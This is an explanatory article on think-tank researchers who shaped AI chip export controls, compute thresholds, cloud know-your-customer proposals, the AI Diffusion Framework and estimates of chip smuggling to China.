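# The researchers who led compute governance and chip policy at think tanks

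## The five researchers, and the first case for controlling AI chips (2019 to 2022)

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") it uses. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Chips are physical goods that very few companies can make, so a government can count them, license them or block their export, which it mostly can't do with software.

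Saif Khan, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and Erich Grunewald produced much of the think-tank analysis on how governments might control AI chips. Khan was the first, writing a series of papers between 2019 and 2021 on why the United States and its allies should control China's access to chipmaking. In October 2022, the US government adopted rules that resemble some of his proposals and contradict others.

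### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. It runs huge numbers of identical calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions largely in sequence. Developers train large models on thousands of these chips at once. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the research group Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, and the rest to better chips and longer training runs.

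Nvidia designs its chips and pays a factory, or "fab", to make them. In 2020, a leading-edge fab cost more than $10 billion, and only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were producing the most advanced generation of chips. The fabs depend on machines from a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

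The US controls exports through licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists products by their technical specifications and names the countries or buyers for which an exporter needs a licence. Officials then judge applications under a stated policy. They have usually approved applications reviewed "case by case", but under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the exporter gives a strong reason. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence.

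### Five careers

None of the five started out in compute policy. Khan has physics degrees and spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, partly at Hewlett-Packard, before he joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Heim trained as a computer engineer and co-founded Epoch, now Epoch AI. He has led compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to his Lawfare author page, and compute research at RAND, the large American policy research organisation, according to his Just Security author page.

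Fist built machine-learning software at the Australian firm Eliiza and then worked on strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, according to the profile *Tim Fist* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank where Khan now works too. ITIF's *Tim Fist* also lists doctoral research at Oxford on the security of AI chips. Egan previously worked on 5G security, foreign investment and supply chains in the Australian Prime Minister's department, according to *Janet Egan* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence-minded think tank in Washington. Grunewald has a degree in computer engineering and was a programmer before he joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *Erich Grunewald*.

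In the table, "by" marks a date at which a publication or profile already shows the person in the post.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Policy posts, in order | Latest listed position, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | Intellectual property lawyer | CSET (by December 2019, until at least March 2021); National Security Council; then the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Commerce Department, relative order undated | Distinguished Technology Fellow, IFP (by October 2025) |
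| Lennart Heim | Computer engineer; co-founder of Epoch | GovAI (by 2023); RAND (by January 2025) | Independent researcher (by spring 2026); adjunct fellow, GovAI |
| Tim Fist | Eliiza; Fathom Radiant | CNAS (by 2023); IFP (by June 2024) | Director of Emerging Technology Policy, IFP; adjunct senior fellow, CNAS |
| Janet Egan | Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | CNAS (by early 2025) | Senior Fellow and Deputy Director, Technology and National Security Program, CNAS |
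| Erich Grunewald | Programmer | IAPS (by 2023) | Senior Researcher, compute policy team, IAPS |

Heim's entry is easy to get wrong because GovAI's page *Lennart Heim* still lists his RAND titles, while he now writes of RAND in the past tense. Just Security's page *Janet Egan* lists Egan as a deputy director, but the older CNAS biography does not.

The order of Khan's government posts is less clear. A biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where he was a visiting professor, places him at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. It lists CSET as his previous policy job, so the NSC post came directly after CSET. His work for the committee on the Chinese Communist Party came later, because the House of Representatives created that committee only in January 2023. He also advised the Commerce Secretary. The U.S. Department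 of Commerce's *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives his title as Senior Advisor, while IFP's profile *Saif Khan* gives it as Counselor. IFP lists the Commerce post first, which suggests it was the most recent, but gives no dates.

### Khan's argument for chips as the point of control

In April 2020, Khan and Alexander Mann published CSET's *AI Chips*, which starts from the observation that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export controls because they spread too easily. That leaves hardware, which is worth controlling only if AI developers cannot make do with worse hardware, as most of the paper argues.

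The case rests on both engineering and economics. For decades engineers doubled the number of transistors (the switches that do a chip's calculations) on a chip roughly every two years, and general-purpose processors improved so fast that specialised ones were hardly worth designing. As that pace slowed, specialised chips became more worthwhile. AI chips do many calculations in parallel, use less precise numbers and keep data close to the circuits that need it. Khan and Mann estimated that a chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor offered a gain equivalent to 26 years of progress at the old rate.

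The economic half is that older chips cost more to run. Their larger transistors use more electricity, and over a few years the power bill exceeds any saving on the purchase price. In a short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) estimated that a chip made with state-of-the-art technology was at least 10 times as cost-effective over a three-year life as a similar chip made with old technology. A design specialised for AI gave a further factor of 10 to 1,000 in training, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

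The larger figure compares the best AI chip with an old general-purpose processor, which no serious developer cut off from the best chips would fall back on. They would use older AI chips or weaker domestic ones, so their penalty would be mostly the first factor, the manufacturing one. That penalty depends heavily on where a government sets the cut-off. Khan later estimated that chips just outside a 16-nanometre cut-off cost about 5 times as much to make and run as the 5-nanometre chips of the day, and chips just outside a 28-nanometre cut-off about 13 times as much. (The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation; smaller is newer.) A fivefold cost is a real handicap when training a leading model could already cost $100 million, as Khan and Mann put it, but a state that cares enough can pay it.

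### Why the machines rather than the chips

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper for the Brookings Institution and CSET, proposed selling China leading-edge chips but withholding the machines that make them. Khan thought that ending chip sales to China, the obvious policy if leading-edge chips matter, was the wrong place to start.

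Their evidence was that chipmaking had become concentrated in a few companies and countries. Ninety-four companies operated or planned plants that could make chips at 180 nanometres, the level of 1999, but only three did at 5 nanometres. The equipment market was even more concentrated, with firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands holding over 90% of it and China about 2%. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold lithography machines that could produce chips at 90 nanometres or below at scale. Equipment made up as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, so a country that could not get the machines effectively could not build one.

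China was spending heavily on fabs but little on replacing the foreign tools inside them. The government planned to put $150 billion into its chip industry over ten years. State support equalled more than 40% of revenue at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, compared with roughly 1% to 3% at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. One state fund put 65% of the first $12.7 billion it spent into fabs and 8% into equipment and materials. Khan and Flynn concluded that the three supplier countries could halt the programme by acting together. They estimated that this would cut China's share of world chip capacity, weighted by quality, from 3% to 0.2%.

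That estimate assumes that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below as imported machines wore out. Khan had become more cautious by January 2021. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), he called the loss of existing machines speculative and rated a 45-nanometre threshold only "moderately effective", since SMIC already had plenty of suitable equipment. He now thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometres would work better. The choice between those two was largely about money. A 28-nanometre threshold would hurt China more but also cost the toolmakers more, since he projected that China would spend $7.5 billion in 2021 on equipment for chips at 28 nanometres and below, and only $1.1 billion at 16 and below.

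*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* is the fullest statement of Khan's position. It builds on a survey of existing rules, Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, and on a map of who makes what, Khan (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. He set the options out as a decision tree:

- Try to slow the growth of China's fabs, by denying them lithography machines, other chipmaking tools, or both. Controls on materials and on design software for the fabs can reinforce this.
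- If that fails or proves politically impossible, try to slow China's chip designers. American firms held 96% of the market for chip-design software, but Khan treated this as a backup because software is easy to pirate and the controls could damage the firms that sell it.
- If either works, China still has to import its best chips. Only then control the chips themselves, and only for dangerous users and uses.

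The paper gives several reasons for the order. Chipmaking machines are hard to smuggle because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the seller's staff to install them. Khan knew of no case in which anyone in China had diverted one. He also argued that toolmakers would recover their lost sales, because world demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are. A fab that China could not build would go up in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, with the same machines. Chipmakers, by contrast, would permanently lose most of the revenue from chips they could not sell to Chinese customers.

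Khan argued that controls needed a presumption of denial, because licensing officers working case by case tended to approve applications. Supplier countries should restrict only goods that China could not make itself, and only if they acted together. To win allies' support, he suggested research funding equal to the profit their firms would lose, and argued that the United States should restrict its own tools as well as asking the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs. He also wanted large purchases of cloud computing vetted, because a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company to rent the chips it was not allowed to import.

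Khan presented a shorter version to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 March 2021, at a hearing titled *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*. He wrote in his testimony that no single country controlled enough of the supply chain for unilateral trade controls to work (Khan 2021). He asked for tighter multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and generous funding for the CHIPS for America Act, a programme of subsidies for domestic fabs. When Senator Rob Portman asked whether $37 billion was the right amount, Khan called it an "initial down payment" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee 2021).

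### The rule of 7 October 2022

Nineteen months later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced new controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing, covering both chips and the machines used to make them (Atlantic Council, *United States–China Semiconductor Standoff*, 2023).

The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two tests. The first was an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training spreads one job over thousands of them. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, narrowly met both tests. Its interconnect speed was exactly 600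 gigabytes per second, and it performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992 (624 × 8). Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, much the same chip with its interconnect speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the interconnect test a year later.

A separate provision covered any chip bound for a Chinese supercomputer with more than 100 petaflops of computing power (100 million billion high-precision operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet or less.

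Under the equipment controls, exporters needed a licence to supply any Chinese plant making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations. The same requirement covered plants making DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned plants were reviewed case by case. The rule also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting such production. The legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* stresses that the rule also cut off China's indirect access to American technology through foreign makers of chips and tools.

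The equipment half resembles Khan's earlier recommendations. He had offered 16 nanometres as one of his two durable thresholds, asked for a presumption of denial, proposed gentler treatment for fabs in China owned by allied companies, and described how the foreign direct product rule could apply to chips made abroad.

The chip half of the October rule does not match what Khan had proposed. He wanted exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses", but refused to the military, supercomputing centres and abusers of human rights. In a 2021 comment to an advocacy group, printed in China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, he said controls should reach their security goals "while minimizing collateral effects". The October rule set a technical ceiling for every buyer in China, including commercial buyers such as a shopping website. Khan had suggested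 closer oversight of AI chips in particular, but he proposed starting with sales reports and then restricting specific actors whose conduct raised concern.

It departed from his conditions in two other ways. Washington acted alone in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to matching equipment controls only the following year. Chinese AI firms could also still train models on chips rented through the cloud, inside or outside China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* pointed out.

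There is little public evidence of how much Khan shaped the rule. IFP describes his NSC post as covering semiconductor, AI and quantum policy, which would have put him close to the subject, but neither that profile nor the one from ARLIS mentions the October rule or shows that he had started at the NSC by then. The overlap between his proposals and the rule is weak evidence that he helped write it. The industry moved to a new transistor structure that needs new tools at sixteen nanometres, so anyone drafting an equipment rule would have considered drawing the line there. CNAS had also recommended allied controls. Khan had, however, published a detailed case for the equipment controls well before the government adopted them, and had argued against a chip ban as broad as the one that came with them.

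### Would controls push China to build its own?

Critics were already arguing that controls would backfire before the October rule. In 2021 the trade economist Chad Bown made this case about the Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei replaced American chips with Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and European ones, he wrote, so the policy hurt American firms and left the security threat in place. It also gave chipmakers a reason not to invest in the United States, where they would face limits that no other country applied. Khan largely agreed, which is why he insisted on acting with allies and preferred controls on equipment, which could not be replaced in the same way.

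A sharper version came from the companies he proposed to restrict. 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) reports that Pasetti, a representative of the equipment makers' trade association SEMI, accepted multilateral controls in principle but found the case for singling out equipment inconsistent. Think tanks wanted chip sales to China to continue because the industry needed the revenue, a ban would spur Chinese firms to make their own chips, and China's dependence gave the United States leverage. All three reasons also apply to equipment. The argument is a good one, though SEMI had an obvious interest in making it.

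Khan answered both objections in his papers, though not in response to Pasetti. On revenue, he argued that machine sales would move to other countries, while chip sales would not. He also argued that China was already trying to become self-sufficient and was least likely to succeed in equipment. China's lithography company, SMEE, had reportedly built a 90-nanometre tool and planned a 28-nanometre one, which was expected to have less than a third of the output of leading commercial machines. CSET estimated that China was at least a decade away from commercial EUV. Khan conceded that if the allies controlled only lithography, Beijing could spend billions a year on that one problem, and "a surprise is possible". He therefore favoured controlling every hard-to-replace tool, so that China would have to solve all the problems at once. Controls would also stop foreign engineers from passing on know-how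 and leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer advanced fabs to sell to.

The last claim is the weakest. A Chinese fab that cannot buy from ASML or Applied Materials has a strong reason to buy from a domestic supplier it would once have ignored, and young toolmakers need early customers. Khan assumed that the fabs would decline before the toolmakers caught up. He had good grounds for this assumption in 2021, but his data could not show whether it was right.

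The other part of his reply depended on continued chip exports to China. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in state subsidies to China's own industry. As long as customers could buy the best chips abroad, their spending undermined the government's plan. Khan and Flynn wrote that chip exports should continue "to avoid import substitution by China's domestic chip fabs". The October rule removed that safeguard for AI chips. It gave Chinese designers such as Huawei a home market without Nvidia's best products, while the equipment controls made it harder to get their designs manufactured. Analysts have disagreed ever since about whether the second effect outweighs the first. Later production figures bear on the question. On 30 November 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances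 domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026) reported on Washington's latest plans to tighten the controls, and Chinese commentators were still predicting a faster shift to domestic chips.

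## Compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and the AI Diffusion Framework (2023 to May 2025)

The October 2022 rule used chips to hold back a rival country. In 2023, Heim, Fist and Egan were working on how governments could also use chips to see who might be training the most capable models, at home as well as abroad. A government can work this out roughly if it knows who controls a great deal of compute. This idea led to legal duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and to a US proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further and tried to require licenses for AI chips almost everywhere in the world.

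### The case for compute as a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, which AI development also needs.

They gave four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre with heavy power and cooling equipment. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make it. Besides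 the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

Detectability is the weakest of these. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most data centres also do ordinary business computing. Finding out requires the owner's cooperation, which is why Heim and Egan put so much effort into cloud companies.

Sastry and colleagues described three ways a government could use compute: to see who is developing AI, to steer resources towards some projects, and to enforce rules. Their examples range from reporting requirements to limits built into chips. They disagreed about which of these were desirable and did not endorse them all. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would burden but might also shield from smaller rivals.

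They warned that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and that central control over compute would give a dangerous amount of power to governments, or to companies that captured the regulator. Some harmful models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 operations to train, and researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. The authors therefore wanted controls only on industrial-scale AI computing, and only against harms too large to put right afterwards. Data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a narrow regime is at least possible.

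### Thresholds as a first filter

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer. For most language models, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

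Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, so the same model would have faced safety duties in Europe but no reporting duty in the United States. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounted to about 20 months of growth.

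Heim and Koessler (2024) defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while calling compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Compute is still a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, a cloud company can check it without seeing any code, and cutting it usually makes the model worse. Tests of a model's abilities measure more directly what regulators care about, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer can game them.

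They therefore proposed two stages. Crossing the threshold should first trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, plus a few precautions such as securing the model against theft. The lasting safeguards a developer needs should then depend on the test results rather than the compute figure. If the model proves harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.

The EU's AI Act broadly works this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission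 can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Where thresholds stand in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
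| New York | 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue test | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US federal government | No general threshold; the 2023 order used 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |

The EU has the strictest regime. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, but Mondaq notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

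The 10^25 threshold has become outdated. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted a handful of models above it. By April 2026, tens more were likely to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold appears to have been the same when the enforcement phase began. This is awkward because the Act defines the abilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler had inferred that the threshold would have to change as the leading models advanced.

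California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It followed a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because a test based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. New York's RAISE Act was also stricter at first, but Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that brought it close to California's law. The federal Commerce Department had proposed regular reporting under the 2023 order but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

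### Three ways round a threshold

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that any fixed threshold would soon be obsolete. The strongest evidence for this came a few months later from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time on many tests.

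Heim replies that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, as he and his co-authors had written in the February 2024 paper, but the compute needed to reach the best level rises because the leading developers use better methods on more chips. A threshold that moves with the leaders therefore still covers the models whose abilities nobody has seen before. I think this reply succeeds if the worry is about surprises at the frontier. If the worry is a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold works only until models trained with less compute gain that ability too. Heim and Koessler recognized that lowering the threshold to follow efficiency gains would eventually catch start-ups and academics.

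Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a harder problem for compute thresholds. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, however capable the large model is. The EU's method helps a little, because it counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example wrote one trillion of those tokens, it would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total would still be far below the 10^25 threshold. If it wrote all 15 trillion, the total would exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, which would leave the small model below the threshold in both cases. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed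 distillation more directly, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million.

Heim and Koessler's advice to leave later training out of the compute count has also dated. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run. The EU and California were right to ignore the advice and count such training.

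Compute spent running a model poses a separate problem for training thresholds, because a reasoning model can give a better answer by working on a question for longer, with no change in its training compute. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, but they acknowledged that thresholds would lose value if that run came to matter less. Heim gives a better answer in his work on cloud companies, where he points out that running a model at scale also takes chips, and that the firms renting them out can measure that use too. This keeps compute useful to regulators for longer, but it doesn't fix a threshold that counts only training compute.

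### Know your customer, for chips

In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips identify their customers and report suspicious ones, as banks must. The October 2022 rule had not covered rented chips, and American cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting them.

The scheme would cover only customers approaching a very large amount of compute, initially about what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The provider would:

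- record the company's registration, directors and purpose, and identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%;
- check these details against official registers;
- watch for changes in use, such as a customer who had asked for chips to run a model but seemed to be training one;
- report the customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile.

A high-risk customer might be on the Entity List, have strong ties to a country of concern, be unable to explain its funding, or want much more compute than the leading models needed. Providers would keep the other records themselves. They would not have to look at customers' code or data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and know how the chips are connected.

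Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting chips to China, which a bill in the House of Representatives had proposed. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip. A ban would also push Chinese customers towards other suppliers.

Egan and Heim compared their scheme with bank reporting, but American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then began to split large transactions into small ones, and an AI developer could do the same by spreading a training run over several cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but competition law might hinder them. The scheme's two aims may also call for different thresholds. A high threshold keeps costs down and suits the oversight of frontier models, but a military laboratory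 in China might want far less compute than GPT-4 took, which would leave it well below the threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, developed the plan further and gave providers four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off those who break the rules. Much of the paper is about whether providers could do this without reading their customers' data. Heim and his colleagues thought providers could probably use chip-hours, power use and traffic between machines to tell training from ordinary use and estimate the size of a training run. Checking which data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a safety test, would need privacy technology that was not yet ready.

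They also suggested measuring the *rate* at which a customer uses compute. A customer who trains for a month with each of three providers may stay below the threshold for total compute at all of them, but will need a very large cluster each time. They estimated that a 10^26 run would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The standard figure of 990 trillion operations per second for each chip gives closer to 38,000, so a regulator who used their estimate would set the threshold for the rate too high.

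The plan is least convincing where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or close partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were, because both then gain from ignoring problems. Heim and colleagues proposed outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers, which would add a second layer of regulation.

The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024. Its proposed rule would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers, and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The rule was much broader than what Egan and Heim wanted in that it covered even a foreign customer renting a single ordinary server, but narrower in that it left out Americans. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to add American customers who used enough compute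 to train frontier models. Critics said the identity checks would threaten privacy, hurt American cloud companies abroad and do little against hackers. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and the proposal stalled. The government addressed rented compute again in a rule of November 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS released the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Earlier rules had covered China and countries through which chips might reach it. The framework required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, then relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer was:

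- The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced almost no limits.
- Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland, came under national caps.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off.

The standard cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million points of processing performance up to 2027, on the scale BIS introduced in October 2022. An H100 scores 15,824, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the cap, which exempted most universities and ordinary businesses.

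Large cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could also apply for trusted status. If they met security and reporting standards, they could then build in the middle group without using up national caps. They could place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Companies based in the middle group could apply for a more limited status, which allowed up to about 320,000 chips per country by the end of 2027.

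The framework also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved, much like the moving threshold that Heim and Koessler had discussed.

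Heim published an analysis of the framework at RAND within days. He read it as an offer as well as a restriction, because countries would get American chips and cloud services if they accepted American security standards. The offer works only while countries cannot get these elsewhere, and he thought China could not supply chips abroad on a comparable scale. The risk was that countries subject to the caps would start looking for alternatives. Egan put more weight on this risk. In a CNAS report of July 2025, after the framework's withdrawal, she argued that Washington should help partners build AI data centres with American technology and attach security conditions to the deals.

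Khan's role in the framework is not publicly documented. His post at Commerce would have covered it, but his public profiles do not credit him with the rule or show that he was there when officials drafted it.

The industry's objections to the framework came mostly from companies that sold chips or rented them out abroad. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" on the day of its release, and Oracle warned that it would hand the world market to Chinese competitors. Both stood to lose sales. Microsoft, which could expect trusted status, accepted the security standards but asked the new administration to drop the caps for friendly countries. Anthropic supported the framework and wanted it to exempt fewer chips from licensing.

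The allies' complaint was harder to dismiss. The rule put ten EU members in the top group and left out the other 17, dividing a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that buys American weapons on a large scale, was in the same group as countries with close ties to China. US officials could point to the risk of chips leaking through less strict customs systems, but they never explained in any detail why they placed each country where they did.

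On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of it on 15 May. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, and it promised a replacement. The national caps never took effect, so nobody found out whether they would have pushed countries towards Chinese chips, as Nvidia and Oracle predicted, or towards American security standards, as the Biden administration hoped.

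## Chip smuggling and proposals to track chips (2023 to December 2026)

Export limits work only if chips stay with the buyers who declared them. AI chips are much easier to smuggle than the chipmaking machines that Khan wanted to control. A server with eight H100s, worth about $400,000 at one smuggler's prices, fits in a crate and runs without an engineer from Nvidia. From 2023, Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate how many chips smugglers were taking to China, and Fist also worked on ways to verify a chip's location.

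### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Grunewald began with a 2023 report for IAPS, written with Michael Aird, on possible smuggling routes, quantities and countermeasures. That October, Fist and Grunewald published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* with CNAS. They guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. They gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort.

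Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, eleven times their previous estimate, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Between the two estimates, journalists had found brokers in China selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

The estimate comes from a model with two smuggling routes. In one, many small sellers in China obtain chips through shell companies abroad. In the other, a few real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist chose a range for each input, and a computer drew values from those ranges many times.

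| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 | 150 |
| Chips per seller per month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 | 10 |
| Chips bought by each front per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those chips sent on to China | 40% | 99% |

They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the shell-company route on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

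The result comes largely from the shell-company route. The geometric midpoints of its two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives 117,000 chips a year. The total ranges from fewer than 8,000 with both low values to 1.8 million with both high values. Most of that spread comes from sales per seller, where the high value is almost 60 times the low one. The number of sellers is better known, because *The Wall Street Journal* had counted about 70 advertising online and confirmed 25 of them.

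Press reports suggested that an average seller sold about 200 chips a year. Seventy such sellers would account for 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist went higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers may have escaped notice. That is reasonable, but it means the median depends heavily on a judgement about unreported sales. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledged that they had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated its difficulties.

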